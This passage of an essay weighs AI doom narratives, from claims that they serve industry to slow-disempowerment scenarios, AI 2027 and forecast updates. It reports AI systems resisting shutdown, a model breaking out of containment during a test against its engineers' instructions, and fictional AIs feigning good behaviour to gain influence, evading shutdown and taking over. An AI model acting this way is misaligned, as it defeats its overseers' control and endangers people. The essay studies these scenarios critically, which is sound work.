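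The transcripts seriously weaken the anecdotes. They weaken the larger fear much less, because a program that resists shutdown only to finish its task is as hard to switch off as one that wants to live. Mitchell says that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI will trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell it to. That exception looks too narrow, because the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face acted against its engineers' instructions. The model didn't show a will to live, though, and Mitchell says its operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

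### Who gains from the story

Ball argues in Prospect magazine that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and has presented technical progress as inevitable. People who accept both ideas will naturally believe these men when they say their product may kill everyone. Ball calls the result "narrative capture" and says he disagrees with the framing, not the probabilities. For example, he wrote in an earlier essay for The New World that reports describing OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue", as if it were a serial killer, drew attention away from the company that had failed to contain it.

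Others argue that doom stories serve AI companies' commercial interests. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that tales of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, agrees that they advertise the technology's power. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that leading companies warn about advanced AI and then argue that only prominent companies like them should be licensed to build it.

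A warning can help to sell the product even if the person giving it is sincere. Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, and Wennerberg presumes the same of AI safety researchers generally.

A motive for telling a story doesn't settle whether the story is true. If AI companies would warn of extinction whether or not there was any danger, their warnings wouldn't be evidence either way, and somebody who gave extinction a 5% chance before hearing them should still give it 5% afterwards.

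Ball has a stronger point when he complains that interviewers never ask where the numbers come from. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% seems to him "plucked out of thin air", and a Nobel prize doesn't make up for the missing reasoning. But low numbers need explaining too. Grba argues that superintelligence would be a unique event, with no precedents against which to check predictions. If so, precedent can't support a confident dismissal of the risk either.

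### When forecasts resemble fiction

A person who believes in AI doom only because of *The Terminator* has no good reason to believe in it, and should change their mind on realising this. A doom scenario's resemblance to a film is, by itself, much weaker evidence against it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at an AI safety organisation who had scoffed at Soares and Yudkowsky's book and found it ridiculous that an AI would decide to break out during a laboratory evaluation. The writer now thinks it was wrong to dismiss the more extreme fears, and attributes the earlier confidence to a lack of technical understanding. The breakout that OpenAI's engineers failed to prevent killed nobody, but it also happened during a test, and it would have seemed contrived in a film.

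Fiction and fact may also resemble each other because engineers copy what they read. Grba describes how novelists such as Isaac Asimov and William Gibson gave ideas to several generations of scientists, and how some university courses use science fiction to teach AI. He thinks this influence has made certain ideas attractive regardless of their merit. He may be right, but an engineer who grew up wanting to build a machine from a novel is also more likely to try. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky's predictions of superintelligence inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create the laboratories now working on it, so the predictions helped to bring about the conditions they warned of.

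Landau-Taylor's better argument against doom is that earlier predictions of it failed. Stanley Baldwin, the former British prime minister, said in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* popularised the fear of mass starvation in the 1970s. Landau-Taylor writes that people expect an apocalypse within twenty or thirty years, then gradually stop discussing it. He grants that such failures may have little bearing on the careful, abstract case for doom, and that each prediction deserves to be judged on its technical merits. The record is even weaker evidence against extinction because, as Bostrom pointed out, anyone able to look back will see a past without one. It is stronger evidence against predictions of collapse, because a collapse would have left survivors to observe it.

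## The view that catastrophe could come slowly and without a villain

Past collapses left survivors, and researchers seldom find a single blow that fully explains a collapse. Societies could decline slowly, from several causes at once, until a small shock was enough to bring them down. Liu and colleagues draw on this record when they write that "historically civilisational collapses are boring".

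To separate what strikes a society from what makes it fragile, they borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, such as houses that fall down easily. Exposure is whatever brings the two together, such as building those houses on a fault line. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can't be used to calculate the risk of the end of the world, but it shows that people can intervene in three places. Halving the vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard, so reinforcing houses helps even though people can't prevent earthquakes.

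Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities partly by how they arise. Some result from doing nothing, like the lack of a programme to deflect asteroids. Others are side effects of what people do, like the world's reliance on a few staple crops. Governments keep some on purpose. Nuclear weapons that are ready to launch at the first warning of an attack may deter enemies better, but a false alarm could start a war. The list also includes the public's habit of dismissing disaster scenarios as *Terminator* material. A silly-sounding story can therefore add to the danger, because governments are unlikely to prepare for something that voters laugh at.

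AI can worsen these weaknesses without being superintelligent. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which might catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a dictator find opponents, or reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons and so tempt an enemy to strike first.

The formula suits spectacular AI risks better than slow ones, though. A hostile superintelligence is plainly a hazard, perhaps one so great that strong institutions would make little difference. Liu and colleagues accept that this is true of a few extreme dangers. In the slow scenarios, people adopt AI because it is useful, and the adoption itself creates the weakness, without any outside hazard.

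### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told a story of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first half starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Reported crime is easy to count, but a police force can lower it either by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them. It is also easier to tell whether an advert won a vote than whether that vote helped create the society the voter wanted.

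Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so Christiano expects it to advance easily measured goals much faster than goals that are hard to measure. In his scenario, people at first notice when a measure diverges from the real goal, and they correct the measure or ban the worst tricks. As the world grows more complicated, the corrections become too hard for people to work out, so they hand that job to AI too, which again pursues something measurable.

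Companies then make most of their profits by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors still own the companies, but their advisers only convince them that they affect the world. The police create a false sense of security and hide their own failures.

Nobody in this story can say when things went wrong. People get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree about whether the world is getting better or worse. Christiano admits that the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some countries may try to stop, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people couldn't simply change their minds later. Once they have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees, they have nobody else to do it, and the employees could stop them from taking it back.

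Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), thought the ending far too mild. An AI trying to cut crime might begin by improving education and removing lead pollution, but Hobson saw no sharp line between those measures and using nanotechnology to rewire people's brains. The disagreement is about how powerful the systems become. An AI somewhat better than today's advertisers at raising a metric might produce Christiano's world, while a vastly more capable one with the same goal might leave no people.

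### Small harms and a trigger

Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that small harms from AI build up until society can't recover from a shock. She contrasts it with a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe. In the accumulative case, ordinary AI systems each damage one cluster of institutions, rather than affecting everything at once as a superintelligence would, and the damage spreads where the clusters connect. Society may partly recover several times, but it generally becomes more fragile.

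She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Criminals break into household devices and governments watch everybody. People might cope with any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

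Kasirzadeh calls this story a "perfect storm" and mentions the disaster film that made the phrase popular. The build-up takes years and has no turning point, but the ending is dramatic enough for a film. Any survivors would probably date the catastrophe from the cyberattack, much as people date the First World War from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic showed how fast trouble can spread, but most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted recovered. For the collapse to be irreversible, as her argument requires, there must also be some reason why people couldn't rebuild.

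### How institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a decline that needs no trigger. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people even as well as they do. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems have always needed people to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than the steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

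In the economy, companies need people's work and pay them wages for it. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies sell coffee because people with wages want it. But if AI does the same work better or more cheaply, a company that replaces its staff gains an advantage, and its rivals have to follow. Employers and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which speeds up the replacement. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, which would look like good news to workers, and then collapse before automation is complete.

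Ideas have needed people to hold and spread them. A belief that destroyed every community holding it would tend to disappear too, which has limited how harmful a successful belief could be. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas without people, that limit no longer applies. Kulveit and colleagues give the small, early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. The character did little harm, but it spread partly because it was easy for machines to reproduce.

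States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator depends on police who could refuse an order. Political scientists call countries that live largely on income such as oil revenue "rentier states". Their governments can be less responsive to citizens, and they keep the loyalty of the army and the elite by sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues fear that tax from AI companies could put many more governments in the same position.

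Fixing a problem in one part of society can make another part worse. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. That replaces the lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer needs them. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

### One tax office, stage by stage

In one hypothetical case, a national tax office buys an AI system to answer questions and check returns. Waiting times and errors fall. The office lays nobody off, but it doesn't replace people who retire. A few years later the system also chooses whom to audit. Officials still sign every decision, but they overrule so few that signing becomes a formality. The office stops training inspectors, since nobody expects the job to last.

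By this time the companies it audits use AI to prepare their returns, and the two sides' systems settle most disputes overnight. Parliament rewrites the tax code so that machines can apply it consistently. The new code closes many loopholes, and no human can follow it. A citizen who wants to challenge a bill asks an AI to do it, and often wins.

Meanwhile the source of the money changes. In this invented example, the office starts with 100 units of revenue a year:

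| Stage | Tax from people | Tax from AI-run companies | Revenue lost if every citizen refused to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Middle | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Late | 30 | 270 | 10% |

In the middle stage, people pay the same taxes they always did, and the government has twice as much to spend. Public services are probably better than ever. But the citizens' strongest threat, to stop paying, would now take away only half of the government's budget.

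In the late stage, wages have collapsed, and the office sends most households more than it collects from them. A new government wants money for power stations and lets these payments fall behind the price of food. People protest and vote, and the payments go up a little. Few of them have jobs, so they can't strike, and the treasury would survive a tax revolt.

A novelist would struggle to choose a climax from these stages. Each change has a sensible reason and benefits somebody, and people could reverse almost any of them if it were the only one. The most important loss comes in the middle, but hardly anybody suffers until late, when no obvious decision is left to fight over. Most plots put a choice and its consequences close together, but here they may be a generation apart. There is also no villain, since the officials who bought the first system only wanted shorter queues.

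Kulveit and colleagues would call the middle stage relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs. Nothing in the table implies that relative disempowerment must lead to absolute disempowerment. A government that could ignore its citizens might still look after them out of habit or decency, but the danger is that they couldn't make it do so.

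### The same decline with worse machines

In *Slopworld 2035*, the pseudonymous writer titotal imagines a decline in which the AI, unlike the tax office's, is bad at its job and people use it anyway. A corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires 99% of the architects and offers customers a chatbot. A property developer uses it to design an art deco apartment block. The basement is in the wrong place, there is no boiler room and black mould grows in the flats. But the design is so cheap that the developer makes more money than he would have with a human architect. The tenants live with these defects because a housing shortage leaves them with little choice.

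The same thing then happens in medicine, therapy and teaching. When experts complain, the companies say the experts are only protecting their jobs. The government lays off 90% of air traffic controllers, and planes crash. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes escaped balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age. Like Kasirzadeh's scenario, the story is undramatic until its ending.

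titotal argues that the catastrophe in the story requires much less capable AI than other AI catastrophes do, and that even a perfectly friendly AI could cause it through incompetence. People's trust in AI only has to grow faster than its abilities. titotal also doubts the scenario, partly because the public already dislikes technology companies and would push back. The plot works only because a few rich people have gained control of politics and the media.

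Its picture of the technology is also out of date. titotal pointed to language models that did badly on olympiad mathematics, but in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It is now harder to believe in a chatbot that can't plan a boiler room, though the threat of misplaced trust may be more convincing, because people are more likely to stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

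### Whether people would put up with it

Public resistance is also central to Jedlička's (2026) objections in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same, and leave out negative feedback, in which resistance grows the further a change goes. As a result, he thinks, the public in their scenarios mostly looks on while society slides towards disaster.

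History suggests that people resist when technology threatens their work. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI often threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

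People also act on what they expect, so a false rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superintelligence causes enough upheaval to redirect AI development, possibly before superintelligence exists.

The charge of passivity is partly unfair. Christiano expected populist movements and countries that slowed down. Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length attempts to correct the slide, and argue that many would only move the problem elsewhere. The machine-breakers are also an awkward example, because they lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance would have to be at least as strong as the pressure to automate, and he doesn't show that it would be.

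The tax office example also suggests a problem with timing. Strikes and tax revolts work best while the economy still needs people, but that is also when people have least reason to revolt. This makes Jedlička's point about skilled professionals more important, because if lawyers and programmers lose their jobs early, they will have a grievance while most other workers can still bring the economy to a halt.

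His best argument is that the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is global and permanent, but if even one large region kept people in charge, humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such a region would fall behind its competitors and eventually give in. Whether it would depends on how much a country loses by keeping people in charge, which nobody knows.

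Jedlička imagines futures in which "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, are in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work and independence. He accepts that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order, and he doesn't rule out an AI takeover. If he is right, the slow pathway is less likely to stay slow and undramatic, but it isn't necessarily safer.

### Death, powerlessness or neither

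"Doom" can refer to several different endings. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Evidence that AI could do severe harm doesn't establish any of them. An argument for extinction has to explain why nobody stops the process and why nobody survives, even in remote places where people depend little on modern infrastructure. An argument for permanent powerlessness has to show that people have not only delegated decisions to AI but also lost every realistic way of taking them back.

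Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and outcomes that don't:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent endings once a catastrophe has happened. They don't estimate any of these quantities, but invented figures show how the formula works. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance and Q is 90%, the chance of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent ending is 1%. Adding a 3% chance that people slide into permanent powerlessness without any catastrophe brings the total to 4%. Looking only for disasters would then miss three quarters of the risk. Somebody who thinks people could always reverse a slow loss of control would put the last term at zero.

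Extinction is the hardest step to explain in a slow scenario. One flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) runs from capable AI to its widespread use, then to lost jobs, and ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues say gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, and they explain more of how this could happen. AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers could stop making things that only people need.

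This could kill a great many people. But a very productive economy could feed everybody for a small share of its output, so mass starvation would also require that nobody with power was willing to pay. Even then, some people might survive by farming land that no business wanted. Killing them too would require taking the last of the land or making the planet uninhabitable. By then the process would look more like Hobson's AI, which never stops pursuing its number, than like the tax office.

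The case that people would become powerless is stronger, because Kulveit and colleagues explain both how people would lose their bargaining power and why they would struggle to regain it. It is harder to show that the loss would be permanent. The oil states they mention still rely on human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, so there is no example yet of a government that can do without people entirely.

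People may also disagree about how bad this ending is. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that calling it existential involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity would have lost an enormous amount if it could no longer direct resources towards its own ends, even if people lived comfortably. They would count a permanent loss as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity could never recover its potential.

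If Jedlička is right about resistance, a slow loss of control might not end in death or permanent powerlessness. A country could go through decades of unemployment, bad government and unrest and still recover, which would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

A slow decline can also end suddenly. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them more of it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves people temporarily unable to recover from a widespread failure, and many automated systems stop cooperating at once. He calls this "going out with a bang". In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

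An author who writes an undramatic story may still think catastrophe could come quickly. Christiano noted in the same post that if AI advanced fast enough, his expectations would look more like the familiar "caricature" of a sudden takeover. In November 2026 he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. In his 2019 story, by contrast, people grow richer for a while and may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

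## The view that detailed scenarios help people think

Christiano, Kasirzadeh and titotal all told stories about slow catastrophe, though they could have made their claims in general terms alone. Such stories are partly an answer to people who ask how exactly AI would kill everybody. The usual reply is that the method doesn't matter, just as someone playing the chess program Stockfish can know he will lose without foreseeing its moves. Some people who take the danger seriously find this unhelpful. They argue that even a very clever AI would have to solve practical problems in the physical world, and that some ways of killing everyone must be easier than others. Published stories describe engineered diseases, nuclear missiles, and machine-run businesses that use up the farmland and drinking water. A stockpile of vaccines might help against the diseases but not the missiles, so anyone who wants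 to prepare needs some idea of which method is most likely.

Writing a story also forces people to make choices. Someone who says only that AI might take over doesn't have to decide whether governments would notice or how long it would take. Yudkowsky distrusted novels as a guide to the future because a novelist has to pick one outcome at every step. Defenders think these choices make scenarios useful, because readers can dispute each one and, if it has a date, compare it with what happens.

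### How *AI 2027* was made

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that the 2021 forecast had held up astonishingly well. But it predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, which happened in 2022, and that AI propaganda would rise, which never happened.

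Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, more than a year before the team published it. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis as a game, and on comments from more than 100 people. Lifland said on AXRP (2026) that Alexander, who rewrote the drafts, had spent much less time on the project than the others but had probably contributed a great deal to its success.

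The plot follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2027 its AI comes close to automating programming, and China steals a copy. By September a system called Agent-4 does AI research better than any human. It wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. Staff notice warning signs, someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

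In the "race" ending, they carry on. AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027, and robots and factories multiply. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal that seems to secure peace, but neither has the goals its makers intended. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, which works.

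AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess aimed at accuracy, "not a recommendation or exhortation". It also calls the task impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war in 2027. The team thought the race ending was the more likely of the two. Lifland said that writing the other ending helped them work out what success would require, and that a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were.

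Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) would kill everybody at less than 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. An AI that already controlled everything could keep people alive using very little of its resources. So the authors thought the deaths, the part of the scenario most like a film, might well not happen even after a complete takeover.

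### What the writing exposed

Writing the hopeful ending showed how much depended on luck. The team first tried to have the world slow down for long enough to solve the problem properly, but they couldn't make the international politics realistic. They settled for an ending where a few months turned out to be enough. An essay could have recommended a long pause without saying which governments would agree to it or why. Still, the team's failure to imagine such an agreement doesn't prove that it's impossible, and in 2026 the same group published a plan for one, *AI 2040*.

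The details also let other people ask questions they couldn't have asked about the bare claim that AI might take over. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why a superintelligence would wait two years before attacking. Lifland answered that it would want to be sure it could survive without people. He conceded that it might be odd for the AI to be confident that humans can't regain control but not that it can support itself, and said the team hadn't thought much about the timing. Filan also asked why Agent-4 succeeds at once in giving its successor the goals it wants, when people find this so hard. Lifland's main answer was that Agent-4 puts in perhaps 1,000 times as much effort.

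A writer who picks the most likely event at every step won't produce a realistic story. Lifland gives the example of something very strange that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The writer would never include it, because it probably won't happen in any given month. But over three years, the chance that it happens at least once is about 67% (1 − 0.97^36), if the months are independent.

Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few strange events, though he adds that including more would have made it easier to criticize, because any particular one is very unlikely. Bostrom advised people to give more weight to boring hypotheses, but a scenario can also be too boring to be realistic.

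### A story for a claim that doesn't depend on it

The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) has a different purpose. In the story, which fills the second of the book's three parts, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and gives it a large set of mathematical problems. Later, a global pandemic comes in waves. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They believe that all routes lead to the same end, and explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that the story follows one of them arbitrarily. They intend the arguments in the first part of the book to make the case.

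*AI 2027* would have been badly wrong if AI had stopped improving in 2025, but no event could refute the story of Sable, because its authors never said it would happen. Attacking the story's details therefore achieves little, but the story also can't gain credibility by coming true. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the book offers vague theoretical arguments and lengthy parables where readers would expect evidence. The arguments are in the first part of the book, and whether they are vague has to be judged there. The story can't support them. Yudkowsky ought to agree, since he has warned against generalising from fictional evidence.

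The authors also slowed the story down. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version, and that the plot could plausibly have jumped from the opening of its first chapter to the events of its third. The slower pace avoids the problem with Yudkowsky's one-second ending, but a reader who takes the pace as typical may expect more warning than the authors do.

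Retelling changes a story further. AI in Context made a 40-minute video about the book, cutting several plot points and making Sable more like today's AI. It then published a list of its changes. Landau-Taylor complained that assumptions get lost as a prediction spreads, and a list like this partly fixes that, at least for viewers who read it.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite skeptics to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, the AI in such stories tends to be unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is worth doing, but an optimist could set the same challenge and find something implausible in every story of doom, because all detailed stories contain unlikely details.

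### A crisis without a killer machine

Both of these stories end with an AI defeating humanity, so they can't show whether an undramatic cause would hold an audience. A better test came on Sunday 22 February 2026, when Citrini Research, a lesser-known investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", co-written with Alap Shah. The piece is a fictional memo from June 2028, when very capable AI has replaced huge numbers of office workers, who have stopped spending. As Lichtenberg (2026) describes it in Fortune, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by 38%. The plot resembles the economic part of gradual disempowerment, compressed into about two years.

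American shares fell sharply the next day, and news outlets disagreed about how much of the fall to blame on the memo. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the "primary reason" for the selling, and The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) said it had caused prices to tumble. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that fiction may have been a partial cause. Fortune (2026) wrote that the memo had "seemingly sparked" the volatility. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) asked whether the fall was really about AI, and noted that the memo had gone viral before people suddenly began to cite it as the catalyst.

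The cautious versions are easier to defend because DePorre himself describes a market that was already nervous about AI, and we can't know how it would have moved without the memo. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which he says panicked thousands of Americans. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, so the memo's effect may have been exaggerated too.

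Even if the memo did move the market, investors needn't have believed it. Suppose it raised their estimate of the chance of the crisis from zero to 3%. In a simple calculation, a 3% chance of a 38% loss would justify a fall in share prices of about 1.1% (0.03 × 38%). Some investors may have sold without changing their minds about AI, because they expected other readers to sell.

The attention is still good evidence that a writer can make an undramatic cause vivid. The memo has no villain or rogue machine, and Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms on Wall Street, rebutted it within days. But the memo has exact figures, a date and a crash, and it warns readers that they might lose their jobs and savings. It would be much harder to interest the same audience in a 30-year loss of influence during which share prices kept rising.

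### Stories that reach governments

In June 2026 a group of European researchers, think-tank staff and investors published *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026). It tells its story partly through Caroline, who fails to persuade Europe to act on AI in time. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) recounts a scene in which the American vice-president threatens to cut off Europe's access to computing power unless Washington gets control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips.

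The authors say the storyline isn't a prediction. They modelled it on *AI 2027*, and the writer Tom Chivers turned their "dry scenario" into something like a novella, because they wanted readers to feel the danger as well as understand it. Unlike Kokotajlo's team, they openly set out to "shake the continent into action". They also believe advanced AI could lead to human extinction, but they gave that possibility little space to concentrate on Europe's independence.

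Mike Pearl, who has published a book of hypothetical scenarios, wants the trend for AI scenarios to end. In *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (Gizmodo, June 2026), he argues that writers of such fiction start with an apocalyptic ending and work backwards, including only the steps that lead to it. He says readers treat the result as a prediction whatever the author tells them, and some of his own readers have asked him for advice. He finds the stories' influence frightening. US Vice-President J. D. Vance says he has read *AI 2027*. Pearl also reports that members of the European Parliament have read *Europe 2031* and that it has informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats.

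Pearl doesn't name a decision that anyone made differently because they had read a scenario. His account of the method also doesn't fit the race ending of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's team say they reached by writing forwards, without aiming at a particular outcome. It fits the hopeful ending better, because there the team assumed success and asked what it would look like. Governments already plan with invented futures, and the team give the example of the American military, which rehearses conflicts over Taiwan. Pearl accepts that speculative stories can clear away "mental fog", so his complaint is mainly about readers who forget that they are reading fiction.

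### Precise numbers and a single path

*AI 2027* contains numbers that nobody could know. In July 2027, for example, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure. According to Longterm Wiki, Gary Marcus called the scenario "undeniably vivid" and said its flourishes reminded him of a thriller, but he thinks it fails as a forecast because it lacks a framework of probabilities.

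That is only partly fair, since the team published separate forecasts with ranges of uncertainty. But someone who reads only the story can easily miss how wide those ranges are. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. According to a note that readers have to click to open, this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, or anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

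The team defends the detail by arguing that vague claims are more likely to be true but give people less to test. The critics titotal and Peter Johnson used that detail to find faults in the model behind the dates. Lifland says the team corrected some of these faults, but he rejects titotal's doubts about the value of such exercises.

Readers can also mistake one path for the whole forecast, although a story with many steps is much less likely than any single step. The team hoped to encourage rival stories and offered prizes for the best ones, but the results disappointed Lifland. Another solution is to publish several paths together, as the Centre for Future Generations does in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which gives each scenario two endings. In the "Plateau" scenario, AI reaches technical limits and ends up doing useful but narrow work, a possibility that Bostrom's advice would also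 favour.

### The year in the title

Lifland thinks the name *AI 2027* was one reason readers focused on the date. Kokotajlo's median (the date he thought AI was equally likely to arrive before or after) was 2027 when the work began, but had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year and because, as Alexander admitted, changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year can fall well before the median. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AI is as likely as not to arrive after 2031. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one.

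Several newspapers missed the distinction. In January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, complained that the Guardian and others had compared its old likeliest year with its new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. But the medians had moved later. These are the two men's forecasts for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually every intellectual task:

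| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Then the forecasts moved earlier again. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping. The forecasters calculated that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead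 of the scenario.

A sceptic could take all this movement as proof that the dates are guesswork. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. But the dates haven't kept receding like the apocalypses Landau-Taylor describes. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median was about 2070, some 52 years away. By January 2026 it was five years away, even after a year of delays.

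The argument that a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous doesn't depend on the year it arrives. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, though, many people will probably conclude, mistakenly, that the whole warning was wrong. But the authors did choose the title *AI 2027*, and it was November 2025 before they added a note at the top of the page saying that they didn't know the date.

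### How the predictions have fared

AI 2027's early predictions have done fairly well. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best AI scored 74.5% on a programming test by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

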